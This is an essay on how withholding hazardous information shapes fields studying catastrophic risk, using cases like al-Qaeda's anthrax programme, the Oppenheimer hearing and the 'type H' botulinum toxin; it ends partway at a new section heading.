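# The costs of restricting information among experts on catastrophic risks

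## Why experts on catastrophic risks withhold information

People who research catastrophic risks, such as an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or the loss of control over a powerful AI system, need some idea of how these catastrophes could happen. They withhold some of what they learn because it could help someone cause one. Nuclear scientists have done this since 1940, when physicists began to hold back papers on fission. Biosecurity researchers, who try to prevent natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks of disease, withhold information under a mix of informal norms and official rules. AI safety researchers must also decide what to withhold, and their subject overlaps with biosecurity where an AI model might help someone design a biological weapon.

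Leading AI companies also withhold some of their findings. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. In July, Anthropic had published two other attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), but neither affected any system in use.

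### What an information hazard is

The usual name for the danger is *information hazard*. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. His definition excludes false information, though that can also cause harm.

People often misread the term "information hazard". Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* points out that it means a risk of harm, not a certainty, so the term still fits research that looked dangerous when it was published and later proved harmless. Some people also use the term for knowledge that harms whoever has it, such as a film spoiler. Bostrom's definition includes such knowledge, but in nuclear weapons or biology the danger is mostly to other people. Bostrom catalogued the harms of information but did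 not try to weigh them against its benefits, so the label alone doesn't determine what anyone should do.

Bostrom's catalogue sorts hazards by how the information travels and by what it does. The second list includes harms to markets, social norms and a person's peace of mind. The first list matters more for catastrophic risk, especially three of its six entries. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without specifics. For example, the idea that fission could power a bomb may be enough for a capable physicist. An attention hazard is the risk that discussing a danger draws harmful people to it, even when the facts are already public. Bostrom reasons that an attacker has to find a good way to do harm among countless options, so defenders who publicly rank their own worst vulnerabilities do part of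 that search for the attacker.

In biology the problem is hard to confine because so much of the field is dual-use research, whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Governments have tried to define the most dangerous work. Until July 2026 the US category was "dual use research of concern", which *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes as work whose products someone could use to cause serious harm with little or no modification. A new policy replaced the old one on 20 July, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies. The new policy (United States Government, 2026) bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines by seven outcomes, including making an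 agent spread more easily and reviving an extinct one.

Experts withhold threat models as well as laboratory results. A threat model is a specific account of who could cause a catastrophe, by what means and how likely they are to succeed.

### From avoiding a topic to state classification

The mildest restriction is to avoid a subject. Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024), in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, wrote advice that the training organisation BlueDot Impact adapted for its introductory course on pandemics. They ask participants not to brainstorm new ways to cause harm and to stick to well-known historical cases. Some of the topics they list as safe are very close to unsafe ones. A group may discuss an imaginary respiratory virus with a 99% fatality rate, but should not speculate about the biology that would produce it. It may note that some companies that make DNA to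 order fail to screen for dangerous sequences, but should not name them.

Some experts talk about their concerns but don't put the details in writing. Bakerlee and Alexanian ask anyone with a concrete worry to leave the details out of emails and web forms and to arrange a more secure channel, such as a phone call. Other experts keep the details within a closed circle, or give each audience a different version. One of the eleven biosecurity specialists who spoke anonymously for *Anonymous answers*, a series by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives national security professionals the facts in detail and the wider biosecurity community a more generic account. This expert may not mention malicious use at all to the general public.

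Partial publication is another option. Atanda and colleagues at the research organisation RAND propose scoring each project for likelihood and consequence. Most projects would go ahead freely, riskier ones would be published without sensitive methods or data, and a very few would stop. AI companies can similarly restrict access to parts of a product. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI would at first limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers.

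State classification is the strictest form of withholding, because the law decides who may know. It applies to new ideas as well as existing documents. A government official interviewed by 80,000 Hours explained that a contractor who discovers a vulnerability while working for the government has to classify it. A newly invented way to kill a million people with a paperclip, for example, might be secret from the moment someone thought of it. Academics who make similar discoveries have no such procedure, and the official thought they struggle without one.

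### Why one scale from open to secret is not enough

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues that the right degree of openness depends not only on the information but also on who could use it and who could rediscover it without help. The paper therefore rejects placing findings on a single scale.

The danger of a piece of information depends partly on who can use it. Only a state can make much use of even perfect knowledge of how to build a nuclear weapon, but a single person can exploit a flaw in banking software. Biological information falls at various points between these, because acting on it takes varying amounts of money, equipment and tacit skill (know-how that scientists pick up at the bench and rarely write down). A hostile government may therefore be able to do harm with a fact that a would-be terrorist could not use.

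Whether to publish a fact that specialists could easily rediscover depends on who the likely attackers are. If they are few and highly sophisticated, they probably know it already, so publishing it mostly helps the defenders. If they are many and unskilled, most of them may be unable to attack because they would never work the fact out themselves. Publishing it is then risky, however obvious it seems to a specialist.

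Lewis and colleagues also consider what a finding adds to what is already available. They compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. The hardest missing piece carries the greatest hazard, and a piece is less hazardous while many others are still missing. By this test, they judge two famous cases differently. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse numbers published their finding that mousepox virus with an added immune-system gene killed vaccinated mice. The fear was that someone could do the same with smallpox, which would threaten civilisation, so Lewis and colleagues would set a high bar for disclosure. A supposedly new botulinum toxin, reported in 2013, seemed to them more like a weapon of terror than a global threat. The researchers who reported it withheld its genetic sequence, but Lewis and colleagues suspect that wider disclosure would have been safer, because more laboratories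 could have assessed the toxin and worked on a treatment.

Withholding information to reduce one risk can increase another. In the H5N1 bird flu dispute that began in 2011, the same mutation data could have helped both an attacker and scientists watching for a natural pandemic.

### The case for withholding

The best-known evidence for attention hazards is a message about chemical and biological weapons that Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, sent to the group's military chief on 15 April 1999. He wrote that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention" by repeatedly saying that they were simple to make from easily available materials. Al-Qaeda's programme began the next month. A journalist found the message on a computer he bought in Kabul after the US-led intervention. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, by René Pita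 and Rohan Gunaratna, includes the text.

This is good evidence about motive, because al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to invent the story. George Tenet, who directed the CIA at the time, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. But al-Zawahiri himself attributed it to "the enemy", and Pita and Gunaratna suggest he may have meant a television appearance in November 1997, when the US defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city.

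The message is much weaker evidence about al-Qaeda's capability. Atanda and colleagues write that al-Qaeda, guided entirely by open literature, assembled a rudimentary laboratory and began to culture anthrax bacteria. The Combating Terrorism Center article they cite describes more setbacks. The initial budget was $2,000 to $4,000. The first scientist in charge could not obtain a disease-causing strain, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor had to abandon the Kandahar laboratory during the 2001 invasion. Public alarm seems to have made al-Qaeda want a weapon without giving it the means to make one.

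Information hazards involve true information, but the claim that drew al-Zawahiri's attention, that these weapons were simple to produce, proved false for al-Qaeda. One expert who spoke to 80,000 Hours thinks exciting stories about plagues made in garages inspire attackers far more than an honest account of the cost, the delays and the likelihood of getting caught. If that is right, the 1999 message is at least as strong an argument against alarmism as against openness.

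Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, worry that bad actors have trouble coming up with ideas and that well-educated biosecurity researchers could supply them. Bakerlee and Alexanian similarly fear that well-meaning discussion groups could end up producing most of the world's new thinking about how to cause a biological catastrophe. An idea can't be taken back once it is released, and if twenty-four people discover a hazard and keep quiet, the twenty-fifth can still release it. This is the unilateralist's curse: when many people can each release something alone, the one who most underestimates the harm decides for all. This is why people are advised to check with others, preferably senior ones, before acting.

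Disclosing a flaw in software often leads to a repair. The people who find the flaw can usually get it patched with some effort, and the threat of exposure pushes the owner to act faster. Bakerlee and Alexanian think that patching a specific weakness in a biological system will often be vastly harder. The human immune system, for example, can't be updated like a program. Many of the best defences, such as cleaner indoor air, good protective equipment and vaccines that manufacturers can adapt quickly, work against a broad range of threats, so the people who build them may not need the details of any one. Some software flaws are also slow to fix. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026 lie in the underlying mathematics, so whole systems have to move to new standards, and the two companies expect to finish moving their own systems only in the first half of 2027.

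A common objection to withholding information is that somebody else will reveal it anyway. Bakerlee and Alexanian reply that this can take a long time. Darwin had the idea of natural selection about twenty years before Wallace did, though it looked obvious once someone had stated it. Another common objection is that a small group of trusted people could safely share the details. Bakerlee and Alexanian reply that vetting people is hard, and point to Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow.

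Lewis and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a hazard also favors withholding information, because underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it. They add that information clarifying the size of a hazard is therefore very valuable, a point that advocates of silence tend to omit.

### What ten years of early disclosure would cost

Bakerlee and Alexanian illustrate the value of delay with a numerical example they call contrived. In it, a new weapon design accounts for 5% of catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years. If nobody reveals the design now, other people will rediscover it and discuss it widely in exactly ten years, which leaves 20 years of exposure. If it becomes common knowledge today, exposure lasts all 30 years. Assuming risk grows in proportion to time, revealing the design today raises its risk by half, and they conclude that the overall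 chance of a global biological catastrophe within those 30 years could rise by 2.5 percentage points.

The last step doesn't follow from the first. The design accounts for 5% *of the risk*, so if the total risk is R, the design contributes 0.05 × R. Half as much again adds 0.025 × R, which is 2.5% of the existing risk. That equals 2.5 percentage points only if the 5% is itself a probability, that is, if this one design has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose the total risk over 30 years is 3%, a figure chosen only for illustration:

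| What the 5% means | Risk from the design over 20 years | Over 30 years | Added by disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of a total risk of 3% | 0.15% | 0.225% | 0.075 percentage points |
| A 5% chance of catastrophe | 5% | 7.5% | 2.5 percentage points |

On the first reading, the total rises from 3% to 3.075%, and the stated harm is more than thirty times too high. But the corrected increase of 0.075 percentage points, or about one chance in 1,300, is not trivial. For a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people, a single disclosure would cause an expected 75,000 deaths.

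The result also depends on when the design would have been rediscovered. If rediscovery would have taken two years instead of ten, early disclosure would lengthen exposure from 28 years to 30 and add only about 0.36% to the existing risk.

This argument depends even more on the assumption that no defence ever arrives. If defenders could block the design completely within five years of learning about it, exposure would last five years whether disclosure came today or a decade from now. Early disclosure would bring the dangerous period forward without lengthening it. The value of silence therefore depends mostly on whether the weakness can be fixed. Each year of silence is a year of safety if there is no remedy, but if there is one, silence may only delay the repair, and it makes matters worse if an attacker finds the weakness first.

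### When suppression backfires

Bostrom, whose vocabulary the advocates of caution use, also warned that "clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire." An adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable and put more effort into it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues see the same danger in late attempts at secrecy, when a public dispute over whether a paper should have been published draws attention to the paper.

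In an earlier draft, *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2009) went further, remarking that the best response to an information hazard is in many cases no response, and that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

People who recommend silence in biosecurity acknowledge that it does harm. When critics complain that their norms stunt the field's thinking, Bakerlee and Alexanian reply, "Agreed, it's awful." Secrecy gives authority to gatekeepers, the people or bodies who decide who may learn restricted information or work on it. Mistakes in a hidden threat model can survive because outsiders cannot check it, and people may then commit money and careers to work based on those mistakes. Status and resentment strain closed groups, while newcomers, partners and governments who could have helped never learn what the problem is.

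## How control of information concentrates authority

Gatekeepers can emerge in a field even when nobody seeks power. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that gives well-meaning people a good reason to consult someone before they release anything dangerous. If everyone consults the same few people, who cannot safely explain their answers, those few come to control what others may learn and work on.

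### The unilateralist's curse and its mirror image

Suppose that 25 well-meaning people independently discover a dangerous fact, and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each has a 5% chance of misjudging this and publishing. The chance that all 25 hold back is 0.95^25, or about 28%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 72%.

Bostrom and colleagues derive the individual error rate from a model in which each person's estimate of the value of acting is the true value, V, plus a random error with cumulative distribution F. If V is negative, the chance that one person wrongly thinks it positive is 1 − F(−V), and the chance that at least one of N people does is 1 − F(−V)^N. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1 and a true value of −1, one person has about a 16% chance of making this mistake, but in a group of five the chance that at least one person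 makes it is 58%. The model assumes that nobody is selfish or biased towards publishing, so a larger group does worse only because its most optimistic member is likely to overestimate the value by more.

Bostrom and colleagues give the historical example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. Rotblat at first vowed to tell nobody, and other scientists may have done the same. When war broke out, he changed his mind and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues say this set off the British bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. They think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak.

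Some of the remedies they consider need no authority. For example, people can demand a larger expected benefit before they act. If true values and the errors in people's estimates both follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, someone who alone can act should do so on any positive estimate. If two people can act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, above 1. The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* also objects that people wrongly treat the curse as a flaw in any group, however rational its members.

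But people often don't know how many others share their secret, and Bostrom and colleagues think the full calculation is usually too hard for people to do. So they also suggest leaving the decision to the group, through a vote or an existing institution, while remaining free to disagree with it. Even letting the tallest person decide would lift the curse, because one person's errors are as likely to go one way as the other.

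In biosecurity, the informal practice has been to ask senior people first, which Bakerlee and Alexanian recommend even before publishing a blog post or launching a hackathon. Asking one senior person works like a rule that the tallest person decides for the group, except that the senior person probably knows more. Asking several is different if any of them can say no, because one objection is then enough to stop a project.

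Suppose that five senior people can each veto the release of useful information, and that each independently has a 20% chance of wrongly objecting. All five approve with probability 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the panel blocks useful information about 67% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues call this "spoiling" and treat it as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Their example is the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution that the other four support.

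The same two groups do much better under other rules:

| Who decides | Harmful information gets out (25 people, each wrong 5% of the time) | Useful information stays hidden (5 seniors, each wrong 20% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one member, acting alone | 72% | 67% |
| One named member | 5% | 20% |
| A majority vote | Less than one in ten billion | 6% |

All the group figures are correct only if people make their mistakes independently, and they usually don't. Senior people in a small field have often read the same papers and trained in the same places, and they talk to each other. If the five always erred together, they would block useful information only 20% of the time, not 67%. But then consulting the whole panel would protect a newcomer from error no better than consulting one member, and the majority vote would lose its advantage too.

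A panel can reverse a veto but nobody can recall a published secret, which is a good reason to tolerate more wrong vetoes than wrong releases. In practice, though, a wrong veto is hard to notice. People outside the panel don't know what it blocked, so they have no reason to ask it to reconsider.

### From advice to gatekeeping

Voting looks far better than a veto, but voters have to know what they are voting on. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem when the dispute is over whether to share the information at all. In a vote among 25 people, any of the 25 could leak it, so experts who fear leaks will prefer a small panel.

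Who gets a vote also matters. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions on Vietnam, when most colleagues with the necessary clearance presumably thought it wrong to do so. If he had imagined a vote among them, he would have stayed silent. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a wider electorate, including people without access, might have approved the leak. That answer is hard to apply to a pathogen, because outsiders can't judge a danger without being told something about it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* observes that people tend to cite the curse when they want to stop somebody else from acting.

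In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks that existing institutions often deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later stages of drug development exist largely to catch such problems. Individual caution matters more for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. Engineered pandemics arguably involve all three. Armstrong notes that when critics challenged gain-of-function research on flu, the researchers relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities. Where no strong institution reviews a decision, people have to rely on informal consultation, and those whom everyone consults are not accountable to anyone in particular.

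Each consultation also makes the next one more unequal. A newcomer describes a worry to a senior colleague but not to peers. If the colleague advises against pursuing it, the full reason may itself be hazardous, so the newcomer hears only the verdict. After a few years the senior colleague has heard dozens of such worries and can compare them, while the newcomer knows only their own and has little choice but to defer on the next one.

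*How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar complaint. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and it has drawn many people into work on catastrophic pandemics. The post describes a culture in which junior people defer to senior ones without fully understanding their decisions. Senior people themselves disagreed about what counted as hazardous, so newcomers couldn't learn a settled rule from them. The post also links this deference to a narrow list of favoured interventions and to policy advocates who cannot disclose their reasons.

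### One funder's position

The post's author wrote that all community-building in effective altruist biosecurity was "essentially gate-kept by Open Phil", the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Its staff were chronically short of time and unusually cautious about information hazards, even among experts. According to the author, nobody could learn their reasoning from one-to-one conversations well enough to copy it, let alone criticise it.

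The post disclosed that Open Philanthropy had funded the author's research. The criticism has some credibility because the author had an inside view and a reason not to offend the funder. None of the replies disputed it, and a grantmaker at another organisation praised the author's candour about influential funders. But the claim covers only one part of biosecurity, and the author did not list any projects that Open Philanthropy had stopped.

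*How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy*, a rough analysis from about early 2024, estimated that philanthropists spent about $1 billion a year on biosecurity, of which effective altruist funders supplied roughly 4%. Governments spent far more. But for work aimed specifically at global catastrophes, the author agreed with a reader that effective altruists probably supplied more than 80% of the philanthropic money. The author, who did the analysis under contract to Open Philanthropy, had little confidence in that figure. Still, a researcher could work on vaccines or disease surveillance without ever dealing with Open Philanthropy, while one who wanted charitable money to study the worst engineered pandemics would have had few other funders to approach.

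Advice and money also came from some of the same people. The May 2024 version of Bakerlee and Alexanian's guidance gives participants three outside contacts for questions about information hazards. Two of them, Bakerlee and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, are now on the biosecurity team of Open Philanthropy's successor, and Bakerlee already worked for Open Philanthropy in 2023. A student with a half-formed worry might therefore take it to someone who may later decide on their funding. The guidance partly addresses this by offering an anonymous form and noting that the third contact, Alexanian, is not a grantmaker in the field.

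Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It also turned its programmes into funds that other donors can support. Most of its money had come from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, but across all its causes it directed over $100 million from other donors in 2024 and more than twice that in the first part of 2025. Its *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* page lists more than 140 grants worth over $260 million.

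Applying has become easier too. In a 2026 call for biosecurity proposals, Coefficient Giving asked for an initial statement of at most 500 words and accepted applications from anyone, including people working independently. It referred people who wanted to move into the field to a separate career fund. The team expected to give more than $100 million that year, over half the $191 million it had granted in the area up to February 2024.

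Other funders now support biosecurity too. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to the AI company, made it one of its first priorities, according to Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*. It granted $17.2 million to SecureBio, a nonprofit whose detection team looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs. In October 2026 the British government put £100 million into an AI biosecurity laboratory. Stan (2026) reported in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that OpenAI and Anthropic contributed up to £200 million more in credits and access to their models, rather than cash.

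Applicants can now turn to more than one funder, but the new money doesn't always reach new people. SecureBio, for example, already had Coefficient Giving's support. The new funders also have their own interests, since SecureBio assesses the biological risks of AI models, including OpenAI's. SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* states that the grant doesn't limit what the organisation can publish, and that its evaluators have separate leaders and budgets from the team that received the money. Having several large funders makes it harder for any one of them to close off the field. But these changes don't settle who controls the courses, fellowships and introductions through which newcomers enter, which was the subject of the author's complaint in 2023.

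### What the experts and grantmakers said

The fullest set of expert opinions on the question comes from 80,000 Hours, which interviewed more than a dozen biosecurity experts and published eleven anonymous answers about information hazards. The group included government policymakers, foundation grantmakers and researchers from universities and companies. Some, but not all, belonged to the effective altruism community. They answered on calls or in writing, almost a year before publication.

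80,000 Hours chose people it considered trustworthy and established, all at least in mid-career. Their answers therefore show the range of opinion among insiders but not how common each view is, and they leave out the junior people who have to defer most. The views still vary widely, and at least four of the eleven experts want considerably more openness. Expert 1 would discuss threats but withhold recipes and the genetic sequences of new potential pandemic pathogens. Expert 10 considers whether the listener has the power to act on the information and can be discreet, and often consults trusted colleagues when in doubt. Expert 8 wishes colleagues who find a frightening paper would stop writing another that explains how to misuse it.

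Expert 7 makes the most serious accusation, that a small number of people have used concern about information hazards to accumulate a great deal of power in biosecurity. Expert 7 likes most of them personally, but says that on subjects where the expert knows enough to check their reasoning, "their error rate is not low enough" to justify the trust they ask for. The expert also finds most of the secrets unimpressive, but keeps them to be a cooperative colleague.

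Expert 7 names nobody in the accusation and describes no particular decision, so the accused cannot reply. The expert also doesn't distinguish between people who sought power and people who acquired it by being careful. But the comparison behind the accusation is sensible, because there is no reason to expect someone who makes ordinary mistakes in public work to make fewer in private work, where colleagues can't correct them.

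Expert 11 defends narrow disclosure because they worry most about attention hazards. They note that in the early 1940s the mere possibility of an atomic bomb was among the most closely guarded secrets. They therefore choose each audience carefully, and publicly disclose threat models, examples and even some broad categories of information only when there is no other way to reach the people who need them. They think biosecurity should recruit more experts but never become a mass movement.

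The comparison with the atomic bomb fits a new kind of weapon better than biological weapons in general, which the public has known about for decades. The two experts also disagree more about trust than about the danger. Expert 7 accepts that sharing carries real risks. Expert 11's answer relies on someone to decide who needs to know, but it doesn't explain how anyone would find out if that person chose badly.

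Some replies to the 2023 post suggest that the circle was less closed than it seemed. Alexanian explained that the guidance was meant for reading groups and new entrants because they were the most likely to feel intimidated or forced to defer. She and Bakerlee had also grown used to repeating the same advice. Written rules reduce dependence on private conversations, at least for the cases they cover. The post's author answered that reading groups are themselves "softly gatekept" and that the guidance didn't cover blogs, tweets, shared documents or conversations with AI models.

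Alexanian also listed objections she expected from colleagues she respects. Some would prefer explicit policies to personal interventions. Others would consider the guidance an attention hazard, because readers learn from it that there is something to find. Those who favor more openness would say that it encourages secrecy and deference. One commenter had called Alexanian a senior figure, which she found flattering but confusing, since many of her collaborators had worked on biological risk for a decade or more. Another commenter said the mistake arose because she posts and gives talks, while people with far more experience are less visible. A newcomer who follows the advice to ask someone senior may therefore ask someone well known instead.

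The grantmaker who praised the author's candour ran the biosecurity programme at Effective Giving, which advises donors, and thought information hazards were only one of many reasons the field was opaque. Effective Giving also shared less because writing things up takes time and because of concerns about public relations and relationships with prospective donors. The grantmaker considered these obstacles easier to overcome and hoped to share more. Expert 8 makes a similar point about governments, which usually avoid accusing other countries of having biological weapons programmes because they want to work with those countries later, not because the accusation would be hazardous.

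An outsider who gets no explanation for a gatekeeper's silence can't tell whether the gatekeeper is withholding a dangerous fact, is too busy to answer or is worried about a donor's reaction. A gatekeeper who cites hazard when the real reason is embarrassment is unlikely to be caught. The post proposed a telephone hotline for questions about hazards and a secure online forum. Both would give newcomers faster answers, but trusted insiders would still decide what to share, with no formal appeal.

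### The Oppenheimer hearing

Unlike a funder, a government can revoke a person's security clearance, and with it the legal right to hear classified arguments. The clearest case of a clearance being used in a policy dispute is that of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos that built the first atomic bombs. After the war he chaired the scientific advisory committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the American nuclear programme.

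The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. That October the committee considered whether the United States should rush to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful. All eight members present opposed a crash programme. They doubted the existing design, feared the programme would divert resources from atomic weapons, and had moral objections. Oppenheimer and five others signed a statement that such a bomb "should never be produced". The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence and the commissioner Lewis Strauss pressed for the bomb, and President Truman decided in their favour in January 1950. Most of the argument took place in secret, among a few people with clearance.

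In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and secret information, and in December the commission, which Strauss now chaired, suspended his clearance. Most of the charges concerned communist friends, relatives and causes from before and during the war. They included the false story he had told security officers about Haakon Chevalier, a friend who had mentioned a way of passing information to the Soviet Union. The final charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, even after Truman's decision, and had discouraged other scientists from working on it.

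The Atomic Energy Commission already knew about most of Oppenheimer's communist associations in 1947, when it let him keep his security clearance. Eisenhower had since tightened the security rules, which gave officials a reason to review the case again. But the charges now also cited Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb, so officials were using his scientific advice as evidence about whether he could be trusted.

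A three-member board heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. Control of information shaped the hearing. Oppenheimer's lead lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, had no clearance and had to leave the room when witnesses discussed classified matters. The commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, had clearance and could confront witnesses with documents the defence had never seen. The FBI also tapped Oppenheimer's telephones and sent Strauss reports on his conversations with his lawyers.

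The hearing split the physicists. Hans Bethe, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi testified for Oppenheimer. Rabi pointed out that Oppenheimer was only a consultant, so the commission could stop asking for his advice if it disliked it. Teller testified that he considered Oppenheimer loyal but would feel safer with the country's vital interests in other hands. Luis Alvarez, another physicist who had wanted the hydrogen bomb, also testified against Oppenheimer. Many colleagues shunned Teller for years afterwards.

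The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing enough to raise doubts about his future role. On 29 June the commission upheld the result four to one, a day before the clearance would have expired anyway. The commission's majority relied on his associations and on defects of character, including the Chevalier story, and disclaimed any objection to his views on the bomb. The dissenters were the only scientist on each body, the chemist Ward Evans on the board and the physicist Henry Smyth on the commission.

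Oppenheimer admitted lying to security officers, so the case against him had some basis. But it is hard to answer Rabi's point that the commission could have stopped relying on Oppenheimer by letting his contract lapse. Revoking his clearance, which he never got back, also shut him out of secret discussions with everyone else and marked him publicly as a security risk.

On 16 December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision to revoke his security clearance. She cited a flawed process that broke the commission's own rules. Historians could show what went wrong because the case left behind written charges, a hearing transcript and two dissents. When a senior colleague quietly advises a newcomer to biosecurity to drop a project, the newcomer has no such record to challenge.

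## How hidden threat models distort risk estimates and priorities

People who can't check a judgement often have to act on it anyway, so they copy the conclusion. Their agreement can then make a mistake look better supported than it is.

### The toxin that no antitoxin could stop

Botulinum toxin, which certain bacteria produce, is the most poisonous substance known. By 1970 scientists had found seven types, A to G, and the US government later stockpiled antitoxins against all of them. In October 2013 Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health reported an eighth, "type H", in bacteria from a baby with botulism. The team said no available treatment could neutralise it.

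The claim rested on tests in mice. *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, from the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP, reports that the researchers dosed mice with the strain together with each of the seven antitoxins, and none worked. The strain made both the new toxin and a larger quantity of the familiar type B. The team also raised its own antitoxin in rabbits, and this protected mice but was fairly weak.

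Arnon asked the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* to publish the discovery without the toxin's gene sequence, in case somebody used it to make a weapon. The editors waived their usual rule that authors deposit such sequences in a public database. According to Scientific American, they planned to add the sequence once an antitoxin existed. One of the journal's outside reviewers had objected that the paper had little value for medicine or biodefence without the sequence. The reviewer accepted that releasing it at once was too risky, and suggested waiting a year or two and then publishing everything.

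The editors' plan assumed that the existing antitoxins had failed, and nobody outside Arnon's circle could check. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) reconstructed events from interviews and internal emails. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked Arnon for the strain in 2011. In May 2012 he met officials from several federal agencies. An army scientist who was there said everyone from the government wanted the strain so that they could test the stockpiled treatments. That September an official at the National Institutes of Health wrote to Arnon that, if the talks were going nowhere, he would "simply declare defeat" on what might be a serious vulnerability. The CDC received the strain in January 2014.

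Other specialists couldn't get the sequence either. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School asked for it, and says Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Rummel wanted at least part of the sequence, because without it laboratory tests couldn't identify a patient poisoned by type H. He also suspected the toxin was just a hybrid of known types. Eric Johnson, who had studied botulinum toxin for 30 years, questioned the discovery in a letter to the journal, *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H* (2014). His laboratory specialised in purifying toxins and could have settled the matter, but he didn't have the gene. California's health department chose not to reply to the letter.

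The department had also told reporters that it withheld the sequence because federal agencies had asked it to. In April 2014 it admitted to NPR that this was untrue. The agencies had supported publication and had never recommended leaving the sequence out.

Once the CDC had the strain, it took less than a year to find that the stockpiled antitoxin worked, as GBH's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported in December. Robert Tauxe of the CDC compared the toxin to the scissors on a Swiss Army knife. The scissors cut a protein in the nerve cell, while the immune system recognises the handle. The new toxin had scissors like type F's on a handle very like type A's, so antibodies against type A could stop it. The full study appeared in June 2015. Its first author, Susan Maslanka, told CIDRAP that the California team had used an older military antitoxin, which she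 guessed may have been less potent than the stockpiled one.

Doctors and officials therefore had a false report of an untreatable toxin for fourteen months after publication. The CDC had waited at least two years to receive the bacteria, which it could test in one year. Most of that delay came from withholding the bacteria, a separate decision from withholding the sequence. But the sequence would have let other specialists see the resemblance to type A without handling the bacteria.

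In a commentary on the 2015 study, Paul Keim, a former chair of the US government's biosecurity advisory board, praised Arnon's team for considering misuse and the journal for spreading the warning without the dangerous detail. But he thought other laboratories could have been given the strain sooner, perhaps even before publication, and the sequence under confidential agreements. Government scientists eventually had to work out the sequence again, and they published it in December 2014, when they already knew that type A antitoxin worked. The journal had meanwhile been waiting for a treatment that, as Lewis and colleagues noted, few groups were able to work on.

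Later work partly vindicated Arnon. In *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060*, Fan, Barash and colleagues (2019), including Arnon, accept that type A antitoxin neutralises the toxin. But they report that this takes about 500 times as much of the stockpiled product as neutralising ordinary type A toxin. By their calculation, one vial could neutralise at most 54 mouse-lethal doses per millilitre of a patient's blood serum. Patients in one study of food poisoning had up to 32, but the highest level on record is 1,800, so one vial might not be enough for some people. The original alarm was wrong that the antitoxin didn't work, but there was reason to doubt how well it worked. Establishing this took several laboratories with access to the toxin.

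### Curveball and the laboratories on wheels

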